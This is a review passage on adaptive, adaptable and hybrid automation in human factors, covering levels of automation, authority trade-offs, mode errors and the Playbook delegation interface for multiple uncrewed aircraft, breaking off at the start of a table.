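# Adaptive and Adaptable Automation: Who Changes the Level of Autonomy, and Delegation Interfaces such as Playbook

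## The two kinds of variable automation and the problem they address

Variable automation is automation whose share of the work can change while a system is running. In a cockpit, process plant or drone control station, the operator may do a task at one moment and a machine may do it a few minutes later. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, classify these systems by who makes the change. Adaptive automation changes its own level or type of help in response to a signal it detects, while adaptable automation changes only when the operator chooses. Both are meant to remedy problems that arise when automation always does the same amount of the work.

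*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulation that illustrates the difference. One operator supervises an uncrewed aircraft and a ground robot. As the aircraft flies its route, a possible target appears in its camera view as a white square. The operator must zoom in on it and pick the target's type from a list. At the same time, the ground robot may be stopped at an obstacle, waiting for a new route, and radio messages that need answers keep arriving.

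In the adaptive version, software tracks how many changes on a map display the operator notices. If that score falls below 50 percent, automatic target recognition switches on and identifies the targets without the operator asking. The operator gets help when overstretched, without any effort, but did not choose it and may not have expected it. If the score later recovers and the recogniser switches off, an operator who is busy rerouting the robot may leave the next white square alone, believing the machine is still handling it. This is a mode error, an action that is wrong because the operator is mistaken about which setting the automation is in.

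The same control station could be adaptable instead. The operator sees the white square, knows that the robot is stuck, and hands target identification to the recogniser, perhaps for only one area of the map, then takes the task back when the robot is moving. The operator has little doubt about who is doing what, having arranged it. But the operator must notice the overload, decide what to hand over and give the instruction when they have the least attention to spare. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo treat the choice between the two designs as a trade-off between unpredictability (how hard it is for the operator to foresee what the automation will do or which level it will be in) and the operator's mental workload.

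Hybrid automation lets both the operator and the computer start a change. The recogniser might offer to take over and wait for the operator's approval, while the operator can call on it at any time. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls the right to switch "invocation authority", which the operator and the computer can share by suggesting changes and approving each other's suggestions.

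These labels are not fully settled. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call an adaptive system "hybrid" when it combines several triggers, the signals that make it change level. In the NASA report *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, Prinzel (2003) calls automation adaptive even when the pilot and system share control over the changes. In the older literature, it is safer to check who controls the changes than to rely on the label.

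### Levels and stages

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much it may decide without the human. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely operated underwater vehicles. They were interested in supervisory control, in which a person instructs and monitors automation instead of operating a process by hand. The later version of the scale that Prinzel reproduces has ten steps.

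| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the possible actions |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the human agrees |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only on request |
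| 9 | Acts, and its own program determines whether the human hears of it |
| 10 | Acts on its own and takes no account of the human |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. If the operator does nothing, the machine takes no action at level 5 but acts at level 6. An operator whose attention is elsewhere therefore gets the opposite result, even though the recommendation and the screen may be identical. According to Prinzel, researchers broadly agree that adaptive automation can operate anywhere from level 3 to level 9, so "raising the level" may mean anything from offering a shorter list of options to acting without consent.

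A single number also doesn't show which part of the task the machine has taken over. In 2000 Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model with four stages of information processing, each of which can have its own level. For the drone operator, the stages would be gathering the sensor data (information acquisition), working out what the object is (information analysis), choosing a response (decision selection) and carrying it out (action implementation). Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the American THAAD missile defence system as a fielded example. Its automation is fairly high in the first three stages and low in the fourth, so a human still carries out the action.

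Under the model, designers can automate the first two stages heavily if the algorithms are reliable, but where lives are at stake they should keep decision automation at a moderate level and leave the final choice to the operator. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo support this with a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues. Participants in a simulated battle had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to engage it. An information aid listed possible pairings with facts such as distances. Of three decision aids, one gave a ranked list, one the top three choices and one only the best choice. The aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

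The decision aids improved accuracy more than the information aid when the advice was right, and the aid that recommended a single best choice helped most. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped steeply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid, probably because people who had only the facts still had to weigh the options themselves, so bad advice influenced them less. The experiment varied the kind of aid between conditions but never during a run, so it provides evidence about where to put automation but not about when to change it.

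### What a fixed high level costs

Bainbridge's (1983) paper on the ironies of automation starts from the paradox that even highly automated systems need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them. By then, automation had created many jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do" (US National Research Council, *Supervisory Control Systems*, 1983). Three problems with such jobs recur.

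One is complacency, which means checking automation too little because it has usually worked. In the battle experiment, wrong advice did more damage when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time. Making an aid more reliable, but not perfect, can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

Another problem is the loss of situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This loss comes partly from complacency, because operators who check the automation less notice less. It also occurs because people remember actions they generate themselves better than actions they don't. Wickens describes both mechanisms in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history told by people who took part in it.

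The third problem is that operators are worse at taking back manual control. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, cite McDaniel's argument about fighter aircraft. A pilot who continuously watches an automated function can take over about one second after it fails, but one who is doing something else needs several seconds to notice the failure, work out what has failed and choose a response. In many situations the aircraft would not survive that delay, so the pilot has to keep watching and the automation frees no attention for other work. Manual skill also suffers, and many pilots of highly automated aircraft flew by hand from time to time because they feared losing the ability.

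The experiments available in the early 1990s only partly supported these worries. In 1981, Wickens and Kessel found that people who merely watched a tracking task were slower to detect a change in how the system responded than people who steered it. They attributed this to the better feel for the system that steering gives, through the hand as well as the eye. Fuld, Liu and Wickens later found the opposite in a task of assigning customers to queues, where people detected errors better when they believed a computer was making the assignments. But the "computer" replayed each participant's own earlier session, so participants may have recognised the difficult cases. In three experiments by Kibbe and Wilson, automation made no significant difference to how much people remembered from a threat display. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the deficit might be confined to continuous tracking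 tasks.

Wickens later doubted that the costs are inevitable. In 2010 he and his colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that more automation improved routine performance without necessarily worsening the response to failures. He also suggested in Hancock and colleagues that good displays and training for the unexpected could protect operators. Varying the level of automation is therefore one of several remedies. Another is to choose a better fixed level. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved, in an experiment on a dynamic control task.

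When demand rises and falls, any fixed level of automation will give too little help at the peaks or too much in the quiet periods. Earl Wiener, who studied automated cockpits, called automation "clumsy" when it adds work at busy moments or helps when nobody needs help. His example, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo retell, is the flight management computer that a crew must reprogram in the last minutes of a descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. Variable automation is meant to let the operator do the task by hand when there is time, which maintains skill and awareness, and to provide machine help when there is not.

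### From adaptive aiding to delegation

The idea of variable automation predates the hardware that made it practical. Parasuraman, in his part of the history by Hancock and colleagues, traces it to J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 work on partnership between people and computers. Licklider's paper followed Paul Fitts's 1951 discussion of which functions to give to people and which to machines, an allocation that designers fixed permanently. In the 1970s, William Rouse began writing about changing the allocation during operation, and by 1988 he had set out what he called adaptive aiding. Prinzel quotes his requirements that help should increase when a person's performance would otherwise become unacceptable, and that the aid should become simpler to deal with as demands rise. Rouse also thought the aid would quite likely have to start the changes, because a person who needs help is by definition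 overloaded. This is still the central argument for adaptive automation.

Peter Hancock, Mark Chignell and a colleague approached the subject from physiology, proposing in 1985 to redistribute tasks according to signals from the operator's body. Morris, Rouse and Frey, in *Adaptive Aiding for Symbiotic Human-Computer Control*, developed a laboratory task for testing the benefits of aiding. The field still lacked a body of experiments, and the US Navy funded one through a programme on adaptive function allocation for intelligent cockpits. Parasuraman recalled that the programme began in 1980, but that date is hard to reconcile with the report he names as its basis, a July 1990 draft that the Navy published in 1992.

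In that report, Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that design guidance rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and that no one had reliably demonstrated the benefits of adaptive automation in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit. They also described a common view among designers at the time, that the pilot should act as an executive who consents to each level the system adopts, except where inaction would bring immediate disaster. By the definitions above, many early "adaptive" designs were closer to hybrid ones.

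The clear contrast between the terms "adaptive" and "adaptable" came from office software. The subtitle of the edited volume *Adaptive user support* (Oppermann, 1994) distinguishes software that adapts automatically from software that people adapt by hand. In a journal paper the same year, Oppermann (1994) evaluated an extended commercial spreadsheet that could add menu entries and keyboard shortcuts to suit a user's habits. Users accepted these changes if they could control their timing and content. Oppermann did not conclude that users should start and carry out every change alone, so the person later credited with the two terms also made an early argument for the hybrid position.

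Around 2000, some researchers on aircraft and uncrewed vehicles turned to delegation, modeled on a supervisor who assigns tasks to a human team with more or less instruction on how to do them. An early step was the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for Apache helicopter crews that let pilots negotiate with the automation over who did which task. A delegation interface lets a person assign tasks to automation at a chosen level of detail and set limits on how they are done. The best known is Playbook, from the company Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), in which the operator calls a play, a named and pre-agreed pattern of action, as a sports team does.

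### How experiments measure workload and awareness

Most of the evidence on these designs consists of performance scores and measures of workload and situation awareness. The most common workload measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire published in 1988. After a run, participants rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. Many studies use a shortened form, as Parasuraman and his co-workers did with the drone and robot simulation, where overall workload ran from 0 to 100. Ratings are easy to collect and do not interrupt the task, but participants judge the whole run at once, after it ends, so the ratings can miss a short peak of overload.

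A secondary task measures the same quantity through behaviour. The participant does the main task and uses any remaining capacity for a minor one, such as responding to a signal. If responses to the signal become slower or less accurate, the main task is taking more capacity. The method can detect changes during a run, so some adaptive systems use it as a trigger. However, the extra task adds to the participant's load, so Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest using duties that are already part of the job, such as answering radio calls. Physiological measures, such as pupil size and variation in heart rate, avoid the extra task but require more equipment.

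Asking questions that have right answers is the stronger way to measure situation awareness. In the drone and robot simulation, operators received yes-or-no questions as messages during the mission. Some tested perception (whether the operator had registered a fact), and others tested comprehension (whether the operator understood what the facts implied). The experimenters could check each answer against the state of the simulation. This method has faults too, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and a question can draw the operator's attention to something they would otherwise have ignored.

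Self-ratings, in which participants say how aware they felt, have a deeper problem. Participants who missed an event do not know they missed it, so they have no reason to give a low rating. Ratings made after a run can also reflect how well the run seemed to go. Self-ratings therefore measure something closer to confidence than to knowledge. The two are most likely to differ when automation has been working smoothly and the operator has stopped checking it, which is the condition these experiments set out to study.

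## The theoretical case for each side: workload, unpredictability and authority

One of the main arguments for automation that changes itself is that people often don't adjust a system by hand. Funk and Miller's *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* (2001) cites Oppermann's finding that users of adaptable systems try only a small fraction of the available settings and often put up with a poor fit. An adaptive system should remove the work of learning how to change the settings and then changing them. In the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate programme, for example, software inferred a pilot's intentions from the pilot's actions and adapted the displays and automation to suit.

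Harry Funk and Christopher Miller had worked with this programme and with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. They found that pilots were highly critical of automation that did not behave as they expected, and that such a system was difficult to make correct enough for pilots to accept. Designers had been weighing the operator's workload against how well the system suited the situation, and Funk and Miller argued that they also had to weigh unpredictability.

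### The three-way trade-off

Funk and Miller used "adaptiveness" to mean how well a system fits the needs of the moment, and "unpredictability" to mean its tendency to act in ways the user did not expect or want, even if those ways were technically right. Adapting to changing circumstances requires continual decisions about what to change, when and how. Making these decisions adds to the operator's workload, while leaving them to the machine reduces that workload but makes it harder for the operator to foresee what will happen. The operator and the machine can also divide the decisions in any proportion. Funk and Miller inferred that a system that must adapt to complex situations probably cannot both reduce workload and be perfectly predictable.

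Miller and colleagues later restated this trade-off for a system of a given competence, meaning the system's ability to do the right thing in the circumstances.

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of a drone that has to fly over a target and photograph it. The job divides into smaller tasks such as launching an aircraft, flying to the target and taking the picture, and the flight divides again into a series of waypoints. An operator who sets every waypoint knows the route but has to do all the planning. If the operator instead gives only the command to fly over the target, they have very little to do, but planning software picks the aircraft and the route.

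Delegation therefore makes the machine less predictable too. The operator knows who is flying the drone, but not necessarily how it will reach its destination. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, accepted that automation usually cannot save people mental work if they must know everything it is doing and why. He proposed that the terms of the delegation should determine what the machine reports back.

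A more competent machine eases the tradeoff between workload and unpredictability, whether the operator or the machine makes the decisions. If the operator decides, one instruction can cover more of the job. A drone that can only follow waypoints cannot relieve anyone of route planning, however much authority it has. If the machine decides, it makes fewer wrong choices, and so fewer unwelcome changes. But competence alone does not reduce workload. Miller argues in *Delegation Architectures* that the more authority a supervisor gives a subordinate, the more the supervisor's workload falls. An operator who approves every leg of a capable planner's route gets little relief from it.

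A competent aid can also be unpredictable. Funk and Miller imagined a driver who has just told someone about needing milk when the car's navigation aid announces a right turn. The instruction may be correct, but unless the display shows that the destination has changed, the driver cannot tell whether the turn leads to the shop or is part of the old route. Funk and Miller suspected that a fighter pilot would distrust an aid that silently supplied the right information every time.

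There is some evidence that people value predictability and accuracy separately. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) reports that greater predictability and greater accuracy each made users much more satisfied with an adaptive interface. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive part more. An unwanted change on a computer screen usually does little harm, though, so predictability may matter more in a cockpit than it did in this study.

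The same tension appeared in 1980s work on human-computer communication, which Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation*. Greenstein and Revesman distinguished a computer into which the operator enters plans from one that uses a model to predict the operator's actions. Entering the plans gave a more precise understanding and better situation awareness but could add to the workload. Prediction need not add work, but Inagaki warned that it could surprise the operator whenever the model was wrong.

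### When the machine should act first

Inagaki quotes a sharper version of Rouse's argument that an overloaded person cannot manage an aid. Rouse wrote that anyone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. This is persuasive if giving the instruction takes about as much effort as the task itself. It is weaker if a few seconds of instruction set off ten minutes of work, or if the operator can give the instruction before the busy period begins. The case for delegation interfaces depends on at least one of these last two conditions being true.

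Sometimes the operator has no time even to consent. The Aegis naval combat system has one mode in which a crew member must press the fire button and another in which the ship's defences act without human input, because a person may not have time to react. Inagaki also cites a ground-collision system for combat aircraft, which is at level 6 on the ten-step scale. It first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot manoeuvres hard enough, the computer does nothing more, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself.

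Inagaki worked out a less obvious case mathematically. An airliner is accelerating along the runway when an alert reports an engine failure. Under the standard rule, the pilots abort the take-off if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1; otherwise they take off and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to slow the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a blown tyre or bird strike can produce symptoms much like those of a failed engine.

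His model includes the chance of a false alert, the chance that the pilot misreads the situation or hesitates, and the cost of a wrong or late decision. From these he calculated the expected loss after an alert for different ways of allocating the decision. He found that neither the pilot nor the computer should hold authority throughout. The pilot should have it far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might be unable to decide whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation. A pilot who hesitates at low speed still has plenty of runway on which to stop, but near V1 the same hesitation can make a safe stop impossible.

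An "engine failure" message means the pilot should stop if it appears before V1 and continue if it appears after, so the pilot has to interpret it just when a quick decision is needed. Inagaki showed that pilots could keep the authority throughout only if the cockpit directly supported the decision, for instance with a message reading "Go" or "Abort". But when he tested improved displays with Takae and Moray in 1999, decisions were still less accurate than when authority passed between human and computer according to the situation. The calculation depends on quantities that are hard to estimate, above all how often a pilot will hesitate.

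In 2012 Inagaki and Sheridan published another argument, based on probability theory, for letting a machine take authority from a human. Any such argument has to account for why the human has not acted, since a pilot who does not respond to a warning may be incapacitated or may have seen that the warning is false. A simple calculation, with invented numbers that are not from their paper, shows how much this matters.

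Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 ground-collision warnings are real, and that pilots fail to respond to 5 percent of the real ones and correctly ignore 80 percent of the false ones. Pilots then leave 45 real warnings and 80 false ones unanswered. A warning is 90 percent likely to be real when it sounds, but if the pilot doesn't respond, that chance falls to 45 in 125, or 36 percent. If pilots instead failed to respond to half of the real warnings, perhaps because hard manoeuvres made some black out, the chance would be 450 in 530, or 85 percent.

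Even at a probability of 36 percent, the computer should pull up, because an unnecessary climb is usually far less harmful than hitting the ground. The same probability might not justify aborting a take-off at high speed, which is itself dangerous. The case for machine authority is therefore strongest where the human probably could not respond and an unnecessary action would do little harm.

The best level for speed can also differ from the best level for workload. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant, comparing levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, where the operator can veto an action, gave the shortest expected time to finish the sequence. Level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator, gave the best results for mental workload. Level 5, where the computer waits for consent, was best on neither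 measure. These were computer simulations, and neither measure shows how well the operator understands the plant at the end of the procedure.

### Surprise, and responsibility without control

Automation that changes level at the right moment can still confuse its operator. Inagaki describes two conditions, A and A*, that differ only slightly. The operator believes A has occurred, but the computer detects A* and does something the operator did not expect. This becomes more likely as the rule for changing level gets more complicated.

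Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, is an everyday example. Despite its name, it need not change its own level of automation, but the driver faces the same difficulty. If another car cuts into the gap and the driver wrongly assumes that the system is now following it, the driver may wait for braking that never comes. Inagaki suggests that designers list every combination of the car the system is following and the car the driver thinks it is following, then trace the events that could turn each one into a collision. A crash is possible even when the driver is right about which car the system is following, since the new car may have cut in too abruptly and too closely.

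How surprising a change is depends partly on its trigger. Operators can learn a rule that ties a change to a definite event, such as an engine failure, but the event is only a rough guide to a person's workload, because the same emergency may overload one operator and not another. Measures of the operator's own performance or physiology fit the individual better. However, the operator is unlikely to foresee when a heart-rate reading will cross a threshold, and the sensors may react to brief fluctuations unrelated to overload. Performance scores also have the drawback of falling only after the operator needed help.

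Two airliners crashed after their computers did something the pilots did not intend. Near Strasbourg, the pilots of an Airbus A320 intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was following a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot of an Airbus A300 unintentionally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He decided to land anyway but did not cancel the mode correctly, so he pushed the aircraft down while the computer made it climb, and each countered the other with more force.

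These accidents are better evidence against automation with confusing modes than against adaptive automation in particular. In both, the computer was carrying out commands it had received, not switching itself on because it detected overload. Mode errors can also occur with adaptable designs, because an operator who controls every change can still be wrong about the current setting. Adaptive automation adds another source of mode errors, because the setting can also change without any action by the operator.

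Another objection concerns responsibility. Charles Billings (1997) and David Woods (1989) supported what Inagaki calls the principle of human-centred automation, which holds that a human operator must remain the final authority and that only the operator may decide when and how the division of work changes. Automation at level 6 or above breaks this rule. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) treats the operator's shift from active controller to passive monitor as especially problematic when society still holds the operator responsible for the outcome. Miller's account of delegation avoids this problem by definition, since the supervisor keeps both responsibility for the work and the authority that goes with it.

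The principle is hard to apply in the last second before V1, when a pilot who has authority but no time to use it is responsible without having much control. The crew could exercise its authority beforehand by agreeing to the rule the computer will follow, but such a rule covers only the events that somebody thought of. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give this as a reason to keep people involved in running plants. Operators have to handle events that the designers did not anticipate, and they are the last line of defence when automation fails.

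The computer that decides when to change the level of automation can also fail, through a software error, a hardware fault or bad data. Inagaki points out that operators may therefore have to watch it constantly, on top of their original work. In that case, an adaptive system adds back some of the workload it was supposed to remove.

### Whether a change is worth its cost

Handing over a task by choice also takes effort, and in 1993 Alex Kirlik showed that this effort can make it rational to leave a good aid switched off. He studied aids that an operator can engage to take over a task, such as an autopilot. These aids remove some work but add the work of programming, engaging and disengaging them. Kirlik modelled an operator with several tasks, varied three features of the aid and three of the surrounding work, and found that for some combinations the best strategy was not to use the aid.

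If adaptable automation is slow to call on, the operator may correctly judge that the help is not worth the trouble. A computer that treats failure to use an aid as a sign of overload may therefore be wrong.

A simple illustrative model compares the two designs by the operator time each is expected to take. When an operator delegates, the expected time is D + q×r, where D is the time to call a play, q is the chance that the play does not fit the situation, and r is the time to repair it. When the system adapts itself, the expected time is M + f×c, where M is the time the operator needs to notice and understand the change, f is the chance that the change is unwanted, and c is the time to recover from it.

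Suppose that D is 20 seconds, q is 0.2 and r is 50 seconds. Delegation takes an average of 20 + 0.2×50 = 30 seconds. If M is 5 seconds and c is 40 seconds, adaptation takes 5 + 40f seconds, so it is faster only when f is below 0.625. If a better planner halved q to 0.1, delegation would take 25 seconds and the threshold would fall to 0.5. If the operator could do the task by hand in 28 seconds, it would be rational not to delegate in the original case, even though the play fits four times out of five.

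The threshold of 0.625 seems too high. It implies that a system could make an unwanted change more than half the time and still be the better choice, which few pilots would accept. The threshold is this high because the calculation leaves out several drawbacks of unwanted changes. Operators who expect them will spend time checking, even when none occur. An operator may also fail to notice a change, which leads to a mode error and not just a short delay. The calculation is also in seconds, which cannot measure the harm of attacking the wrong target. However, it also leaves out a point in the system's favour, which is that an overloaded operator sometimes never gets round to delegating.

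The most important omission is that a second of the operator's time matters more at peak load. If each second at the peak counts as three ordinary ones, it matters which demands on the operator's time fall at the peak.

| When the costs fall | Delegation | Self-adaptation | Adaptation is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in ordinary conditions | 30 | 5 + 40f | f is below 0.625 |
| All at the peak | 90 | 15 + 120f | f is below 0.625 |
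| The operator calls the play before the peak; all other costs fall at the peak | 50 | 15 + 120f | f is below about 0.29 |
| Calling the play and noticing the change fall at the peak; repair and recovery can wait | 70 | 15 + 40f | always |

Peak load does not favour either design if it multiplies every burden on the operator equally. An operator who can see a busy period coming does better to delegate early, and adaptive automation then has to be right about 70 percent of the time to do as well. But if the peak arrives without warning and the operator can leave mistakes until later, adaptive automation does better even if every change is unwanted. In practice, the operator usually has to correct an unwanted change during the peak, so the last row is an extreme case.

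### Separate questions, and designs in between

The level of automation and the authority to change it are separate choices, though the argument so far has treated them as one. A machine can do nearly all of the work, for example, without having the authority to take on more. *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) sets out to sharpen the distinctions between the five terms in its title.

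Adaptive control, a term from control engineering, is a separate idea in which a controller adjusts its own settings as the process changes, as an autopilot might respond differently at high and low speeds. The autopilot still flies the aircraft after the adjustment, so no work moves between person and machine. Sheridan also proposed separate classifications of adaptive automation for direct control, in which a person operates the process, and for supervisory control. The question of authority remains open, and Johnson (2025) describes who can change the allocation, and when, as a central choice in designing adaptive automation.

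Authority also comes in degrees, and Miller's 2005 paper lists seven for whoever takes on a task from a supervisor. With full authority, the subordinate carries out the task without reporting back. At the next three levels, it must inform the supervisor afterwards, allow the supervisor to override the plan, or wait for approval. At the two levels below those, it may only recommend a plan or comment on the supervisor's own plan, and at the lowest level it has no authority.

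The automation's degree of authority can differ between parts of the same job. In the drone example, it might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority over the route to the target, and only recommend how to take the photograph. This lets the operator accept unpredictability where it does little harm and keep control where a surprise would be serious. However, Miller acknowledges that a right to override does not guarantee that a person can step in soon enough or without making the system unstable.

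In hybrid designs, the authority to change the level of automation depends on the circumstances. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes a compromise of this kind for people who control large groups of simple robots. The system can change its own level under special conditions, such as a hard time limit, and the operator chooses the level the rest of the time. Inagaki's take-off analysis has the same structure.

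The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate also took surprise into account when rearranging the cockpit displays. Its software marked down layouts that put information where the pilot did not expect it, but could still select one if the benefits were large enough. A display also showed the two crew members the system's estimate of their current tasks, which they could correct.

In realistic simulated missions, pilots had a significantly lower workload with the system than without it, though they reported having to override or correct it now and then. They rated the task display 4.25 out of 5 for usefulness. Funk and Miller thought the display might have contributed to these results, but the comparison was with no aid at all, so it cannot separate the display's contribution from that of the rest of the system. The results do at least suggest that pilots can accept an imperfect adaptive system if they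 can see and correct what it is doing.

Funk and Miller later drafted rules of "etiquette" for adaptive systems, by analogy with good manners between people. Just as it is rude to burst into a meeting with a customer unless the building is on fire, a system should interrupt a pilot only when the reason is strong enough. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed research up to 2020 and concluded that adaptive systems are more effective when they follow rules like those that human crew members follow with one another.

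In hybrid designs, both the operator and the system can start a change, so the operator has to keep track of changes from two sources. Hussein and Abbass also consider it an open question how to combine the operator's preferences with the system's recommendations. The designer has to decide in advance what happens when the operator and the system disagree, and whether a proposal that a busy operator leaves unanswered lapses, as at level 5, or takes effect, as at level 6.

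## How Playbook works

With Playbook, the operator decides whether to delegate, and software works out whatever the operator does not specify. SIFT developed it to address a staffing problem. Miller, Funk and colleagues wrote in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002) that each uncrewed aircraft then flying in Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers, who often worked with joysticks. DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted one person to be able to control five or more armed uncrewed aircraft in a realistic simulation.

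Nobody can steer five aircraft by joystick at once, so the operator has to give commands that cover more of the work. A sports captain does this by calling a play. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can run countless patterns within a Hail Mary, but if the quarterback keeps the ball and runs, the play is no longer a Hail Mary, even if the team gains as much ground. The name of a play therefore sets a goal and limits the ways of reaching it, but leaves more than one open. A captain with more time can narrow the options further, for instance by telling four players which patterns to run.

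A sports team can call plays because every player has learned the same ones. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* that a machine and its supervisor likewise need a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that both use to refer to the same work. In Playbook, the operator uses an interface to give instructions in terms of this model, a planner turns them into a complete plan, and other software flies the aircraft.

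### The shared task model

Playbook's task model describes what the aircraft do, because those are the tasks the operator will command, whereas task analysis in human factors traditionally describes what a person does. In the example from Miller, Funk and colleagues, the top-level task is "Perform Mission", and below it are combat air patrol, air attack and ground attack. A mission normally includes only one of these.

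A ground attack consists of flying in (ingress), attacking the target and flying out (egress), and can include suppressing air defences. The model also records the order of tasks and the alternative ways to do them. Take-off comes first in the ingress. Assembling in the air is optional, but it must happen before the aircraft fly to the objective. A plan that includes suppressing air defences must use one of three methods, which are artillery fire, a decoy and an auxiliary attack.

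The "ground attack" play covers 2×4 = 8 outlines, because the aircraft can assemble or not, and they can skip air defence suppression or do it in one of three ways. If the operator forbids decoys, six outlines remain. If the operator requires artillery fire instead, two remain, and a further instruction to assemble leaves one, which still doesn't specify the route, speeds or timing. Each instruction takes effort but makes the result somewhat more predictable, which is the trade-off described in the previous section.

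Tasks also have blanks to fill in. "Fly to objective" needs a location, and nearly every task needs a start and end time, though these times are hard to predict for small tasks. Before a mission, the model contains only general knowledge, much like that of a pilot who has not yet been briefed. During planning, the operator creates a specific version of the model by picking tasks and filling in their blanks.

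Designers must choose how finely to divide tasks, and Playbook has two stopping points. One is the lowest level at which an operator would want to give a command, such as "move to position". The other is the lowest level at which the software must reason to produce the behaviour, which could be as detailed as setting the flaps. Miller and colleagues point out that a plan complete in every detail, down to a flap setting of 3.17 degrees starting at exactly 13:42:27.16, would be nearly useless because something would make it obsolete long before take-off. In practice, the only fully specified missions are records of past flights.

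Playbook almost always works with partial plans. A partial plan is ready to fly when it has enough detail for the planning software to fill in the rest, so more capable software needs fewer instructions. By design, though, the operator still has to specify some things the software could choose, usually including the target.

### From a play to a flight

Honeywell funded an early prototype for planning missions on the ground before simulated combat aircraft took off. The upper half of its screen shows the plan so far. The lower half has a list of available aircraft, an area for the ones already chosen, and a map.

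The opening screen offers three missions: interdiction, airfield denial and suppression of enemy air defences. If the operator clicks "Airfield Denial", a menu appears where they can either leave all the planning to the software or fill in some of it by hand. Either way, the operator must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Clicking one of these in the menu and then a location on the map is enough, because the first click sets which blank the location fills.

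The operator can then press a button marked "Finish Plan". As few as five selections can produce a workable mission for several aircraft. An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, can open the ingress task and choose between flying in formation or dispersed, set altitude limits for take-off, pick the aircraft, or add points for them to fly through. The operator can stop at any level of detail and leave the rest to the planner.

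The planner was first called the Mission Analysis Component and later the Planning and Analysis Component. It breaks a large task into smaller and smaller subtasks until it reaches ones that the downstream software can execute. As it does this, it tracks limited resources and deadlines. If one choice uses up the fuel that another would need, the planner can remove the second from the menu or grey it out.

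The planner can either check a plan or complete it. When checking, it tests whether the operator's choices so far can still achieve the mission, so the operator doesn't develop a plan that cannot work. When completing, it fills in everything the operator left open, picks the version that makes the best use of resources and displays the result. The operator can then withdraw any choice and try again. The planner must follow the operator's instructions or report why it cannot. For example, if there is too little fuel on board to reach the target, it must report this rather than silently substitute a closer target.

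This rule makes the automation more predictable than a system that infers what the operator wants. If the operator and the software understand the play in the same way, surprises should come only from parts of the plan the operator left open.

Once the operator accepts a plan, an event-handling component adjusts it from moment to moment during the flight and passes instructions to conventional control software, which moves the aircraft. The architecture diagram labels the planner's output "provably correct", but such a proof can cover only what the model includes. A planner with no data on wind may approve a flight that runs out of fuel in a headwind. For a real-time version, Miller intended the planner to keep monitoring the flight and report when headwinds, broken equipment or enemy action made the plan unlikely to succeed.

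The same task model can support different interfaces. A senior commander with many aircraft might see only the top levels of the hierarchy, while a captain might review every detail. A pilot in flight might tell an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoiter" an area and leave its route and speed to the software. This is quick but gives the pilot only coarse control over the wingman. Later play-calling systems kept a similar division of labour. According to *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022), when an operator of the IMPACT system calls a play to watch a building from the air, one program recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel use, and another does the planning.

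### What an operator can specify

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller lists five ways to instruct a human or machine subordinate and the duty each creates. The table separates resources from other requirements, though Miller treats them together.

| What the operator specifies | Example | What the automation must do |
|---|---|---|
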